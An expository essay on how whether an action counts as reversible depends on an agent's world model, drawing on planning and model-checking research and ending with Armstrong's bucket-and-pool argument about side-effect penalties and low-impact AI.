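# Why reversibility depends on which world model an agent uses

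## What it means for an action to be reversible

An action is reversible when some later action or series of actions can restore the state that held before it. Economists, software engineers and designers of artificial agents all use the idea, mostly to separate mistakes that can be fixed from permanent ones. Whether an action counts as reversible depends on how one describes the world. Suppose a shopper takes a carton of milk from a supermarket's chilled shelf, carries it around for half an hour and puts it back. If the description records only where each carton is, the shopper has undone the action. If it also records the milk's temperature, the action is undone only once the milk has cooled again. If it also records the number of bacteria in the milk, the action is irreversible, because the bacteria that multiplied during the warm half hour remain after the milk cools.

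All of these descriptions are true. Someone counting stock needs only the first, while someone buying milk for a baby has reason to want the third. Which description should determine whether an action counts as reversible? This question is hardest for an agent that does not yet know which features of the world its values are about, because it cannot simply keep track of what matters and ignore the rest.

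An agent is anything that chooses actions, such as a person, a robot or a program. A state is one complete way the world could be under a given description, and an action takes the world from one state to another. An agent's world model is its description of the possible states and how actions change them. The model's state space is the set of states it distinguishes. A coarse model treats several states of a finer model as one, so the model with only cartons and shelves is coarser than the one that includes temperature. A model's ontology is the set of things and properties it uses to describe the world, and the agent can only state its values in those terms. An agent whose ontology has cartons and shelves but no temperatures cannot express a preference for cold milk.

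### The standard and the ways back

Judging whether an action is reversible requires a state space, a restoration standard, and a transition model. The restoration standard specifies which differences from the original state must be gone before that state counts as restored. The transition model is the part of the world model that specifies which actions exist and where each one leads. People often argue about reversibility without noticing whether they disagree about the restoration standard or the transition model.

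The strictest restoration standard requires every feature in the state space to return to its old value. *Practical Undoability Checking via Contingent Planning* (Daum, Torralba and colleagues, 2016) calls an action undoable if it meets this standard, and adds a looser standard for actions that do not. Its example is a toy problem about getting ready to watch a film. Rewinding the film makes it true that the film is rewound and moves the counter off zero. A second action resets the counter, but no action un-rewinds the film, so rewinding is not undoable. It is still "rectifiable", because the agent can reach a state in which everything that was true before is true again, along with one extra fact. This is good enough in the paper's setting, where goals and preconditions only ever require facts to be true, so an extra true fact cannot get in the way. It can get in the way of other kinds of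 goals. A viewer who had stopped halfway and wanted to go on from there would not accept the rewound film as just as good. An agent that is unsure of its goals therefore cannot be sure that the looser standard is safe.

A small example from Eiter, Erdem and Faber's *Plan Reversals for Recovery in Execution Monitoring* (2004) shows why the transition model matters. A puppy is in or out of the water, and wet or dry. A puppy in the water is always wet, which leaves three possible states. The two available actions are putting the puppy into the water and drying it with a towel, which works only on land. The paper uses the puppy to introduce its notation, but its formulas have an odd consequence. Putting the puppy into the water is irreversible because no action takes it out. Drying a wet puppy on land is irreversible too, since the only way to make it wet again leaves it in the water. Both actions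 become reversible if we add a third, lifting the puppy out while it is still wet. Lifting it out, and then drying it if it was dry before, reverses putting it in. Putting it in and lifting it out reverses drying it. The new action makes this difference even though the states and the restoration standard stay the same.

Cloud server administrators face a similar problem. Daum and colleagues point out that many routine operations, such as scaling a server up or down, involve a restart, which may overwrite properties that the provider's interface has no command to restore. The old configuration is still a possible state, but the administrator has no action that leads to it.

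### Definitions from automated planning

The most exact definitions come from automated planning, the branch of artificial intelligence that looks for sequences of actions leading from a starting state to a goal. In *Undoing the effects of action sequences*, Eiter, Erdem and Faber (2008) start with an agent that notices something has gone wrong while carrying out a plan and wants to return to an earlier point. They call a sequence of actions that takes it there a reverse plan, and they contrast action sequences that can be undone with "committed choices". They observe that finding a reverse plan differs slightly from ordinary planning because the agent usually does not know the state it has to return to.

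Morak, Chrpa and colleagues (2020), in *On the Reversibility of Actions in Planning*, proposed a broader notion that takes in the earlier ones. In July 2026 Morak, Chrpa and colleagues, in *On Action Reversibility in Lifted Planning*, restated it compactly. Let *S* be a set of states and *A* the set of available actions, and write *a*[*s*] for the state that results from doing action *a* in state *s*. Then *a* is *S*-reversible with respect to *A* if, for every state *s* in *S* in which *a* applies, there is a sequence π of actions from *A* such that

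π[*a*[*s*]] = *s*.

The equals sign expresses the strict restoration standard, under which the final state must match the original in every feature that the state space includes. A feature that the state space leaves out, such as the bacteria in the milk, does not affect whether the equation holds. The phrase "with respect to *A*" brings in the transition model.

Whether an action counts as reversible also depends on the set *S*. Daum and colleagues describe a bartending problem in which picking up a container undoes putting it down in every state that can actually arise. The reversal fails only in nonsensical states where the container is in the hand and on the table at once. Requiring reversibility in all states, including impossible ones, therefore classifies some actions as irreversible even though they can always be undone in practice.

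An action is *uniformly* *S*-reversible if the same sequence π undoes it in every state in *S* where the action applies. Loading a package onto a truck is an example, because unloading it at the same place always undoes it. The sequence may have several steps. In a standard planning problem about air travel, a flight uses fuel, so flying back is not enough. Daum and colleagues give the reverse plan as refuelling, flying back and refuelling again.

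Once the lifting action exists, putting the puppy into the water is reversible, but not uniformly reversible, because no single sequence of actions undoes it in every case. A puppy that was dry needs lifting and towelling, while one that was already wet needs only lifting. Both starting points lead to the same state, a wet puppy in the water, so the agent must remember where it started to know how to return there. Med, Chrpa and colleagues prove a general version of this in *Weak and Strong Reversibility of Non-deterministic Actions* (2024). If an action overwrites a feature whose earlier value its preconditions do not fix, several earlier states lead to the same state, and no single sequence can guarantee a return to the right one.

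Checking whether an action is reversible can be hard even with a complete model. In *Universal and Uniform Action Reversibility*, Chrpa, Faber and Morak (2021) note that this is in general as hard as deciding whether a plan exists at all, a problem with no known efficient general method. An agent can therefore fail to find a way to undo an action even when its own model contains one. They also identify some conditions under which a conclusion about reversibility in a coarse model still holds in a finer one.

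### When outcomes are uncertain

Many actions have more than one possible outcome, and so do the actions an agent takes to undo them. Med and colleagues call an action weakly reversible if, whatever its outcome, the agent has some chance of returning to the state it was in before. They call it strongly reversible if the agent can follow a policy (a rule for what to do in each state) that is certain to return it to that state eventually.

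One example is a room with a door and a window, where airing the room opens both. Closing the door sometimes fails, and closing the window sometimes breaks it. Airing the room is then only weakly reversible, because the agent may manage to shut both again, but no action in the model mends a broken window. If the window breaks only in a draught, that is, when the door is open, the agent can keep trying the door until it shuts and then close the window safely. Airing the room is then strongly reversible, at least if the door was shut to begin with. If the door was open, this method doesn't restore the original state, because no action in the model opens the door without also opening the window.

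Weak reversibility may offer little reassurance when the original state matters. In another of the paper's examples, a machine at a bowling alley sets all the pins upright. Throwing a ball weakly reverses this, since the ball might knock over exactly the pins that were down before.

The guarantee of strong reversibility depends on what planners call fairness, meaning that if the agent repeats an action forever, each of the action's possible outcomes eventually occurs. Someone who tosses a coin that was showing heads can always restore heads by tossing until it comes up again, but nobody can guarantee how many tosses that will take.

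### Reversibility as a matter of cost

A yes-or-no answer also doesn't show whether undoing an action takes a moment or a month. In *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions*, Canonaco, Pozanco and Borrajo (2026) assign every action a cost and ask how much it costs to get back to the earlier state. Their example is a program that shops online for a user. It searches for a suitable item, adds it to the cart and places an order, which may have shipped by the time the program tries to undo it. Every action costs 1, except returning a shipped item, which costs 10.

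Suppose the program has placed the order and must get back to the state just before, with the item in the cart. If the order has not shipped, the program cancels it, searches for the item again and adds it to the cart, at a total cost of 3. If the order has shipped, the program must return the item, search and add, at a total cost of 12. Both totals assume that adding the item works the first time. The item can sell out before the program adds it to the cart, and then the program has to search and try again. Under fairness it eventually succeeds, so placing the order counts as strongly reversible. But it may have to repeat the search any number of times, so the worst-case cost is infinite.

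Canonaco and colleagues therefore define two budgets. For the weak budget, they find the lowest cost of a successful way back from each possible outcome and take the largest of these. Placing the order has a weak budget of 12. The strong budget is the most that a guaranteed way back can cost, and placing the order has no finite strong budget. Adding an item to the cart has a strong budget of 1. If the item went in, the program removes it, and if the item had sold out, the program searches again. Either step is certain to restore the earlier state. Canonaco and colleagues suggest that an agent could take actions with a small strong budget on its own and ask a human about the others.

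They also ran their method on 1,871 actions from 20 standard planning problems. It found at least a possible way back for 900 of them. Of those, 383 had a guaranteed way back with a finite worst case, never more than two steps long, and 506 had a guaranteed way back with no finite worst case. But 504 of the 506 come from a single problem about air travel, so these counts don't show that unbounded recovery is more common. The method also searches only among actions that involve the features in the original action's preconditions, so it may have missed some bounded ways back.

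Reversibility depends on the state space even when a model includes costs. What the modeller includes in the state determines whether a loss counts as a cost of reversal or as a failure to reverse. The shopping program's states describe only the status of a purchase, so the 12 units it spends on recovery count as a cost. If the state also included the user's bank balance, and recovery used up money, the program would not restore the original state. It would reach a similar state in which the user is poorer.

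### Why an agent unsure of its values would care

Uncertainty about its values gives an agent a reason to prefer reversible actions, because it can still change course if it later learns that it wanted something else. The extra value of keeping a choice open for this reason is called option value. Economists developed the idea for decisions such as whether to build on wild land. The OECD credits Arrow and Fisher (1974) and Henry (1974) with the version that applies here, known as quasi-option value, which requires uncertainty, an irreversible commitment, and a chance to learn by waiting. *Combining Reward Information from Multiple Sources* (2021) applies the same reasoning to an artificial agent that is unsure of its reward function, the rule that scores how well it is doing. By taking fewer irreversible actions, the agent stays able to pursue several candidate reward functions. The paper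 favors an agent that starts on ambitious plans and pauses to gather information just before a step that would destroy option value, rather than one that is cautious throughout.

To avoid irreversible actions, an agent has to recognise them, and for this it needs a state space. If an agent carrying milk around a shop models only the positions of the cartons, it will regard every trip as reversible, even though the milk is ageing and the agent may later discover that it cares about freshness. But if its model tracked every molecule in the shop, almost any action would be irreversible, including standing still, and a preference for reversible actions would give the agent hardly any guidance. Someone therefore has to decide which differences between states might turn out to matter before the agent can calculate how much option value an action destroys.

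## Two small models in which coarse and fine descriptions disagree

Two invented examples, a marble and a lock, show that a finer model can make an action either less or more reversible. Their probabilities follow directly from their rules.

### A marble in a bag

A marble lies on a table next to a bag that holds nine others, and all ten feel the same. An agent drops the marble into the bag, shakes it, and draws one marble out without looking. Has the agent undone dropping the marble into the bag?

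If the restoration standard covers only the number of marbles on the table, the agent succeeds with probability 1, because any of the ten will do. If the standard requires the original marble, the agent succeeds with probability 1/10, the chance of drawing that marble. The two models describe the same events and differ only in their restoration standards.

The figure of 1/10 also assumes that the agent gets one draw. Suppose the marbles have different colours and the agent may look at each one it draws. It can set the wrong ones aside until it finds the original, and then put them back. This takes ten draws at most and 5.5 on average, so dropping the marble into the bag is strongly reversible. If the marbles look the same, extra draws don't help, because the agent cannot tell when it has found the original. Which marble it gets may still matter, for instance if one carries a fingerprint that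 a court will need.

### A lock with three codes

A door locks when it closes, and the lock sets one of three codes at random with equal probability. The right code opens the door, but a wrong entry jams the lock permanently. An agent closes the door and then wants it open again.

A fine model has five states: open, jammed, and locked with code 1, 2 or 3. If a display shows the code as the door closes, an agent with this model can enter the code and reopen the door with certainty. A coarse model has only open, locked and jammed. In this model, entering code 1 at a locked door opens it with probability 1/3 and jams it with probability 2/3. Entering another code or picking one at random does no better, and there is no second attempt. Closing the door is therefore strongly reversible in the fine model but only weakly reversible in the coarse one, even though both models have the same restoration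 standard, an open door.

The fine model helps only because the agent also knows which locked state it is in. An agent without the code cannot follow the strategy "enter 1 if the code is 1, 2 if it is 2, and 3 if it is 3," even though that strategy always works. *Uniform Strategies* (2012) states the general rule that a player in a game cannot use a strategy that calls for different moves in situations she cannot tell apart.

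*A Formal Theory of Knowledge and Action* (Moore, 1985) makes a similar point about plans: an agent has to consider both whether a plan is physically possible and whether it has the information to carry it out. The University at Buffalo reproduces the formal definition, by which an agent *can* achieve a result if there is some action that the agent knows will achieve it. Knowing only that such an action exists is not enough. An agent without the code knows that some code opens the door, but doesn't know which one. The same page applies the definition to a safe. Unlike a wrong code in this lock, a wrong combination just leaves the safe shut, so an agent that had narrowed the combination down to three could try each in turn.

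### Ways back that exist only in the coarse model

A coarse and a fine model can disagree about reversibility for four reasons. One, shown in the marble example, is that the coarse standard for restoration ignores a difference that the fine standard includes. Another is that the coarse model can contain a way back that does not exist, because it joins steps that cannot be taken in sequence from any single fine state.

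Suppose a traveller takes a train from a village to a city with two stations. Trains from the village arrive at North station, trains to the village leave from South station, and the traveller cannot get from one station to the other. A model with only two states, village and city, has a train in each direction, so the trip is reversible. In a model that distinguishes the stations, the traveller is stuck at North. The restoration standard is the same in both models, since the traveller only has to be in the village again. The coarse transition model is wrong because it combines an arrival at one station with a departure from the other.

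This problem is familiar in verification, the branch of computer science that checks whether systems behave as intended. Researchers call a path spurious if it exists in a coarse model but not in the system itself. *Detecting Spurious Counterexamples Efficiently in Abstract Model Checking* (2011) gives an exact test. For each merged state on the path, the test lists the fine states in which the path can arrive and the fine states from which the next step can leave. If the two lists for any merged state have nothing in common, the path is spurious. In the city example, one list contains only North and the other only South.

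*The Modal Logic of Abstraction Refinement* (Piribauer and Zschuppe, 2026) gives an example in which a number rises or falls by 1 at every step. In the coarse model, some sequence of three steps ends at 0, but in a finer model none does. This can happen if the number starts at 0. Three steps always change it by an odd amount, so it cannot be back at 0. But if a model distinguishes only negative, zero and positive, the number can go from zero to positive, stay positive for a step and return to zero. Such a model treats 1 and 2 as the same state, so it allows a step from 1 to 2 to be followed by a step from 1 to 0.

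Ignoring differences between objects can have the same effect. *Skeleton Abstraction for Universal Temporal Properties* (Wallner and Wolf, 2022) describes a process that needs three tokens of the same colour. If the available tokens don't match, the process stops. In a model without colours, any three tokens are enough, so the process continues. The marble example did not have this problem because none of its actions depended on which marble was which.

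An agent can check for spurious paths if it has a finer model. *Counterexample-guided Planning* (2012) describes a procedure that looks for a plan in the coarse model and tests whether each step is possible in the finer one. If a step fails, the procedure splits the merged states that caused the failure and plans again. It stops when it finds a plan that works or when the coarse model contains no plan.

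There can be more than one way to split a merged state. *Correctness Kernels of Abstract Interpretations* (2009) requires that the split separate the fine states where the path gets stuck from those where it could continue. The remaining fine states can go on either side, but their placement affects how much more splitting is needed. In the paper's example, grouping two remaining states with the one where the path gets stuck removes every spurious path at once, while putting them on the other side makes a further split necessary. Finding the coarsest adequate split can be computationally hard, so an agent that tries to make only the distinctions it needs may end up with a finer model than necessary.

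### Ways back that the coarse model leaves out

Conversely, an action can be irreversible in the coarse model and reversible in the fine one. One reason is that the coarse model lacks an action or a record. If an agent deletes a file and its model covers only the folders it can see, no action in that model brings the file back. The deletion is reversible in a finer model that includes last night's backup and the command to restore from it. The other reason, as with the lock, is that the coarse model contains all the actions the agent needs but lacks the detail needed to identify which of them will undo what it did.

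A coarse restoration standard cannot also be the reason. In the proof, the fine states, the available actions, where each action actually leads, and what the agent can observe all stay fixed. A restoration standard sorts the fine states into groups and treats all states in a group as the same. One standard is coarser than another if each group of the second lies inside a group of the first. Ranzato and Tapparo define a coarser partition this way in *Generalized Strong Preservation by Abstract Interpretation*.

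1. Suppose an action is reversible by the finer standard. After the agent does it in state *s*, some course of action leads to a state *t* in the same fine group as *s*.
2. That fine group lies inside a single group of the coarser standard, so *s* and *t* are in the same coarse group too.
3. The same course of action therefore restores *s* by the coarser standard.

The argument applies to each outcome separately, so it also holds when outcomes are random. If a course of action meets the finer standard with some probability, it meets the coarser one with at least that probability. For the marble, the probability is 1/10 under the finer standard and 1 under the coarser one.

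The proof uses only the definitions, but research on Petri nets, diagrams in which tokens move between places, includes a closely related result. It concerns home spaces, which Memmi (2025), in *Home Spaces and Semiflows for the Analysis of Parameterized Petri Nets*, characterises as sets of states that are always accessible. *Invariants and Home Spaces in Transition Systems and Petri Nets* (2023) notes that any set containing a home space is also a home space. Loosening a restoration standard similarly enlarges the set of acceptable states. The published result concerns a return from any state the system can reach, whereas the proof above concerns a return after one action.

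*Invariants and Home Spaces* also gives an eight-state system in which the states shared by two home spaces do not form a home space. Similarly, an agent may be able to restore either of two features but not both together. Suppose someone smokes in a room that was warm and fresh. Opening the window clears the air but lets the heat out, and the only heater is a stove that fills the room with smoke. The smoking is reversible by a standard that covers only temperature or only air quality, but irreversible by one that covers both. An agent that tests features one at a time can therefore overestimate what it can undo.

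So if an action is irreversible in a coarse model but reversible in a fine one, the difference must come from the transition model or from what the agent knows. To resolve the disagreement, one can look for a missing action, record or observation. Loosening the restoration standard further would not identify the error.

### When merging states does no harm

A coarse model produces no spurious paths and hides no real ones when the states it merges satisfy a condition called bisimulation. *Predicate Abstraction with Under-Approximation Refinement* (Păsăreanu, Pelánek and Visser, 2007) defines this condition with two requirements. First, states merged into the same group must agree on every basic property that the modeller wants to track. Second, if a named step can lead from one state in a group to a state in some target group, a step with the same name must be able to lead from every other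 state in the original group to a state in that target group.

Under these conditions, the coarse model is right about whether an agent can return to the merged original state, because the agent can follow any return path in the coarse model step by step in the fine one, and every real return path also appears in the coarse model. Ranzato and Tapparo describe a stronger general result from the verification literature. Bisimulation gives the smallest model that satisfies the same statements as the full system in the temporal logic CTL, a standard language for describing what a system can or must do.

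When outcomes are random, the probabilities have to match too. *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion* (2026) gives the usual definition for an agent that chooses actions and receives rewards. Write *s* ~ *s*′ when the model merges *s* and *s*′. For every action *a*, both states must give the same reward, and for every merged state *C*,

Σ P(*u* | *s*, *a*) = Σ P(*u* | *s*′, *a*),

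where both sums run over the fine states *u* in *C*. In words, the action must have the same chance of leading into *C* from either state.

Leaving rewards aside, the marble example passes this test. There are ten fine states with one marble on the table, one for each marble. Dropping the marble leads from each of them to the full bag with probability 1. Drawing from the full bag leads to each of the ten states with probability 1/10, so the total probability of reaching one of them is 1. A model that records only the number of marbles therefore predicts that number perfectly. It doesn't predict which marble is drawn, and the chance of getting the original one back is still 1/10. The lock example fails the test because entering code 1 always opens the door in one locked state and never in the other two. A model that merges these three states loses information about whether the door will open.

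The condition on probabilities comes from the study of Markov chains, random processes in which the next step depends only on the current state. *A Lumpability-Driven Taxonomy of Strong and Weak Stochastic Bisimilarities* (Romanello, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) traces it to Kemeny and Snell, who called it lumpability. Kemeny and Snell proved that the merged process is still a Markov chain for every starting distribution if and only if the condition holds.

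Romanello and colleagues also point out that merging *all* the states into one always satisfies this condition, though it is usually useless. It would mislead an agent about reversibility, because nothing ever changes in a model with a single state, so every action counts as reversible. No observation could contradict such a model, so accurate predictions do not show that a model includes the differences that matter. The requirement of equal rewards is meant to prevent this kind of merging, but an agent that is unsure of its reward function cannot check whether two states have equal rewards.

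A better method is to begin with the differences that the restoration standard includes and add only what the model needs to predict them. Ranzato and Tapparo discuss algorithms that do this. They start from a chosen grouping of states and split the groups until the result is a bisimulation, stopping at the coarsest one. Applied to the examples here, the method gives different results:

- **Marble.** If the standard covers only the number of marbles on the table, no split is necessary.
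- **Trains.** If it covers only whether the traveller is in the village, the city has to split into North and South, because the train home leaves from only one of them.
- **Lock.** If it covers only whether the door is open, the locked state has to split into three, one for each code.

An agent that cares only about the number of marbles can safely ignore which marble is which, but one that cares only whether the door is open still has to keep track of the code. A world model may therefore need to include details that have no value in themselves, because the agent has to know them to restore something valuable.

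### Models that include too much or too little

Exact models of this kind can be too large to use, so a modeller may have to accept some errors. The possible errors depend on how the modeller decides whether a transition connects two merged states, *A* and *B*. There is a *may*-transition from *A* to *B* if at least one fine state in *A* leads to some fine state in *B*, and a *must*-transition only if every fine state in *A* does. *Abstract Model Repair* (Chatzieleftheriou, Bonakdarpour and colleagues, 2015) uses both kinds in one model, where every must-transition is also a may-transition.

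A model with all the may-transitions over-approximates the system, because it contains every real path and possibly some spurious ones. If such a model contains no way back to the merged original state, the system has none either. *Homomorphisms and Embeddings of STRIPS Planning Models* (2024) gives the equivalent result for planning, that if an abstracted state space has no path from the start to a goal, the original problem has no solution. But a way back in the model may not exist in the system. For example, the train home is a may-transition from the city to the village because it leaves from one of the two stations, and it creates a spurious way back.

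An agent using an over-approximating model can wrongly conclude that a return is uncertain, but never that it is impossible. In the coarse model of the lock, a may-transition leads from locked to open, so the model correctly implies that the door might reopen, but it omits the detail the agent would need to reopen it for certain.

A model with only must-transitions under-approximates the system. Every path in it exists whichever fine state the agent starts from, so it contains no spurious ways back, but it can omit real ones. Suppose a bus now connects the two stations. The traveller can always get home by taking the bus to South if necessary and then the train. But the train does not leave from North, so there is still no must-transition from the city to the village, and the trip is still irreversible in this model.

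One remedy is to let a single coarse action stand for several fine ones, so that "go home" can mean taking the bus and then the train. *Abstraction of Nondeterministic Situation Calculus Action Theories* (2023) builds on an earlier definition of sound abstraction of this kind. Under that definition, if a sequence of coarse actions provably reaches some result, at least one executable way of carrying it out in fine actions must reach the corresponding fine result.

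Păsăreanu and colleagues instead search the fine system by following its real steps, and merge states only in the record of where the search has already been. Every path the search finds is real, and it can find paths that the must-model omits, but it can also stop too early. In one example, the search records only whether a variable *x* is below 2. It reaches the same point in a program with *x* = 1 and with *x* = 0 and treats the two as one state, so it never explores a state that it could have reached from *x* = 0. Also recording whether *x* is below 1 makes the coarse model exact.

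Must-transitions can also mislead an agent that cannot observe the fine state. Chatzieleftheriou and colleagues define must-transitions without specifying which action makes the step. By their definition, a must-transition leads from locked to open, because in each of the three locked states some code opens the door. But an agent without the code does not know which one to enter. Păsăreanu and colleagues define must-transitions separately for each named step, so none leads from locked to open, because no single code works in all three states. An agent that cannot tell merged states apart needs this definition, since it has to choose one action for all of them.

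### When a return must always stay possible

An agent may want a return to its original state to stay possible whatever happens next, not just right after its action. In CTL this is written AG EF *p*, where *p* describes the original state, AG means "at every point on every path", and EF means "on some path, eventually". The formula therefore holds when some path leads back to *p* from every state the system can get into. Strong reversibility, as Canonaco and colleagues define it, has a similar requirement, but only for the states that the recovery policy can lead to.

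If a claim about all paths is true in a may-model, it is also true in the system, because the may-model includes every real path. A claim that some path exists is true in the system if it is true in a must-model, because every path in the must-model is real. *Abstract Family-based Model Checking using Modal Featured Transition Systems* (2018) states both results for families of related software systems. Neither result covers the formula here, because it combines a claim about all paths with a claim that some path exists.

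With no bus, the may-model of the trains has a train in each direction between village and city. A return is therefore always possible in the model, but the real traveller gets stuck at North. A may-model can also make a reversible system look irreversible, because a spurious path can lead to a dead end that the system never reaches.

In the must-model example, a bag with a hole in it holds one marble. The coarse state "in the bag" merges positions over the hole with positions elsewhere. The agent can draw the marble out from any position, so drawing is a must-transition. The marble can fall through the hole and down a drain only from some positions, so the must-model leaves the fall out. The agent can therefore always get the marble back in the model, even though it may lose the marble for good in reality.

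Chatzieleftheriou and colleagues avoid both errors by using each kind of transition where it is reliable. Their method follows may-transitions to find all the states the system might reach, and must-transitions to find a way back from each of them. The answer can be true, false or undefined. They cite an earlier theorem showing that a true or false answer in the coarse model also holds in the full system. For the trains without a bus, the answer is undefined at first, because the only way out of the city is a may-transition. If the modeller splits the city into its two stations, the answer becomes false. If there is a bus, the same split makes it true.

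Their own example is a door that needs a three-digit code and sounds an alarm after too many errors. The first coarse model merges all the open-door states into one state and all the shut-door states into another. When a may-transition leaves an answer undefined, their method splits the merged state into a part where the transition is certain and a part where it is impossible. They warn that repeated splitting does not always lead to a definite answer, though a modeller can always use the full model instead if the system has finitely many states.

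Even without the three-valued method, the conclusion that there is no way back is safer than the conclusion that a return is always possible. Splitting merged states can remove paths from a may-model but never adds a path that the coarser version lacked, so if the model contains no way back, no refinement of it will contain one either. But a split can make the claim that a return is always possible false by removing a spurious way back, or true by removing a spurious path to a dead end.

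Piribauer and Zschuppe study these reversals in general. They call a statement a switch if further refinement can always make it true and always make it false again. They use switches in a proof about all the finite coarse models of a single system. No finite refinement settles a switch, so an agent cannot treat an answer as final just because it stayed the same through several refinements.

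## The bucket of water and the pool

The examples so far came with a restoration standard, but a robot working among people has to get one itself. In August 2019, Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, used the example of a bucket of water to argue that a robot cannot do this without knowing something about what people want.

Armstrong was criticising a line of research to which he had contributed. Human values are hard to specify, so some researchers hoped instead to make powerful AI systems safe by having them change the world as little as possible. In *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, Armstrong and Levinstein (2017) tried to define "low impact" in general terms, so that a system would not modify the world extensively even if given a dangerous goal. Other researchers proposed side-effect penalties, which are costs added to an agent's objective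 for changes that its task did not require. Some of these penalties depend on how hard a change is to reverse, so their designers have to decide what counts as reversing it.

### Three buckets

*Reversible changes* (Armstrong, 2019) describes a robot that can reach its destination by wading through a shallow pool. A bucket of water stands at the front of the pool, and its balance of salts is slightly different from the pool's. The fastest route is to run straight through and kick the bucket into the pool on the way. The question is whether the kick is reversible.

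If a robot kicks a bucket of water into a pool, the kick is reversible if people care only about the rough quantity of water, because the robot can refill the bucket from the pool. If they care about the exact balance of salts, undoing the kick takes a lot of hard work. If they care about the exact molecules, the kick can't be undone. If the bucket holds 10 litres and the pool 50,000, a fresh bucketful taken after the water has mixed contains only about one in 5,000 of the original molecules.

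Armstrong gives three versions of the story to match. The bucket may hold plain water, water carefully salt-balanced for an industrial purpose, or water from the last bath somebody's adored husband took before he died.

These are three restoration standards, each finer than the one before. Reversibility also depends on the transition model. To restore the salt balance, the robot needs salts, purer water, and a record of the original proportions. If it did not measure them before the kick, it lacks information it needs, like the agent at the locked door without the code.

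A chemically perfect copy of the bath water, made from other water, would satisfy the factory but not the widow, because her husband did not bathe in it. A state space that listed the amount of every substance in the bucket would still leave out where the water came from, which is what she cares about.

### The argument in steps

Armstrong's argument runs roughly as follows.

1. Almost every action permanently rules out some exact states of the world.
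2. A measure that counted every such loss would classify almost every action as irreversible, so it would give an agent no guidance.
3. A useful measure therefore has to ignore some differences. It has to call an action reversible if the agent can return to a state similar enough to the original.
4. Which differences it should ignore depends on what people care about, and this can vary while the bucket and the pool stay the same.
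5. Protecting everything that anyone could conceivably care about is no way out, because an agent that tried to do so could not act.
6. So any useful measure of irreversibility has to include some information about human preferences.

Armstrong had defended the first step a few months earlier, in *Simplified preferences needed; simplified preferences sufficient*. By the second law of thermodynamics, every action is irreversible if one looks closely enough, and its consequences spread at the speed of light. Talking about keeping the rest of the world the same therefore requires first deciding which descriptions of the world matter and how small a change to them must be to be ignored.

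The fourth step is more open to challenge, because it is true of the bucket and the pool but not of the world as a whole. If the water is for an industrial process, there is a factory somewhere that needs it, and if it is a keepsake, there is a widow who remembers filling the bucket. A robot that looked beyond the poolside could in principle tell these cases apart. Most of the replies to Armstrong's post depend on whether the robot would need to know anything about preferences to do so, or whether ordinary physical facts would be enough.

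Victoria Krakovna, a research scientist at DeepMind who works on side-effect penalties, thought the talk of molecules distracted from the main point. In her version of the objection, a measure with no information about human preferences could give the same penalty for kicking a precious bucket as a worthless one. Armstrong called this an excellent summary. Put this way, the objection also applies to a robot with a perfect physical model, because it could track every molecule in the bucket without knowing whether anyone cared about the water.

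### Why the robot cannot always walk around the bucket

Alex Turner, defending attainable utility preservation, replied that a cautious robot could leave every bucket alone. He had developed this side-effect penalty and maintained that it needs no view about molecules or ontologies. The *AI Alignment 2018-19 Review* explains that it penalises changes in how well an agent could do by some set of utility functions, which are rules that score how good each outcome is. Turner argued that kicking the bucket changes many of those scores, so the robot would walk around it and do no harm by doing so.

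Armstrong conceded that walking around the bucket does no harm in this setup, but he added a note to his post explaining why it fails as a policy. Any action could do huge and permanent harm according to some utility function, so a robot that avoided all such actions would do nothing. The robot has to be able to kick the bucket when nobody cares about the contents and kicking it is useful. Armstrong holds that only human preferences distinguish the cases where the kick is forbidden, allowed or required.

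His earlier post has a starker example. An AI system has four possible outputs. Three of them turn on coloured lights, and its designers can't remember whether the fourth turns on a yellow light or starts a nuclear war. Most people would call the war the high-impact outcome, but under a utility function that assigns an enormous loss to a yellow light in that room, the war is the cautious choice. Another function could treat every moment of delay as a catastrophe. If the list includes functions like that, even doing nothing is unsafe, so the fifth step is stronger than Armstrong's note makes it.

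One commenter on the earlier post compared this to a no-free-lunch theorem, a proof that no single method can do well on every problem. Such theorems are rarely an obstacle in practice. The commenter suggested that an AI system that described the world in natural terms would probably not regard the yellow-light function as reasonable. Armstrong replied that this was his point, since someone has to define, at least to some extent, which utility functions are reasonable.

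The exchange narrows the disagreement to how hard it is to choose what an agent should protect. An agent cannot protect everything that some utility function might value, but it can protect a limited list of things and still get its work done. Choosing that list requires a judgement about what people might want. The commenter expected a capable system to get most of that judgement right by itself, while Armstrong, after many failed attempts of his own, thought getting it right was much harder than the rest of the problem.

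### Putting the difference into the weights

Krakovna answered that a side-effect penalty has two places to store the difference between one bucket and another. Both fit into a simple formula. For each state *x* that the robot might later want to reach, let *d*(*x*) be how much harder an action makes it to reach *x*. The robot then chooses the action with the highest value of

reward − λ Σ *w*(*x*) *d*(*x*),

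where λ is the weight on the whole penalty and *w*(*x*) is the weight on state *x*.

Designers can first adjust λ, the weight on the penalty. If the robot is on its way to put out a fire at the far end of the pool, they can set λ low so that it kicks the bucket out of its way. Krakovna gives this as the reason to penalize irreversible actions instead of banning them, and Armstrong agreed. λ can reflect how urgent the task is, but it multiplies every loss alike. A robot with a low λ will therefore kick the husband's bath water as readily as plain water, while a λ high enough to protect the bath water will also make the robot go around plain water.

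Choosing λ is itself a problem. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) builds on attainable utility preservation but adjusts λ while the agent runs, with formal guarantees on how often violations occur. Designers no longer have to guess the right value in advance, but they still need some way to decide what counts as a violation, and that decision reintroduces preferences.

The second place is the weight *w*(*x*), which can differ between the buckets. A large weight on states in which the bath water is still in the bucket makes the robot walk around it, while a small weight on states with plain water lets the robot run through. This works only if the state space distinguishes bath water from plain water, so someone has to choose the state space before the weights can have any effect. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Krakovna said that preferences can enter through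 the representation on which a measure is defined, through the weights, or through both.

Krakovna pointed out that people need not supply the weights directly, because a robot can infer some preferences from the state in which it finds the world. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives a reason to expect that state to be informative. It considers an AI agent that starts work in an environment people have already altered to their own benefit, and argues that behaviour unrelated to human preferences typically turns out far worse than deploying no agent, because it undoes what people have achieved. If the existing arrangement had nothing to do with preferences, there would be no reason to expect random disturbances to make it worse.

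This kind of inference should work fairly well for the industrial water, since a precise balance of salts suggests that somebody put effort into it. It works less well for the keepsake, because to a robot that doesn't know about the husband, a bucket of old bath water looks like one that nobody has bothered to empty.

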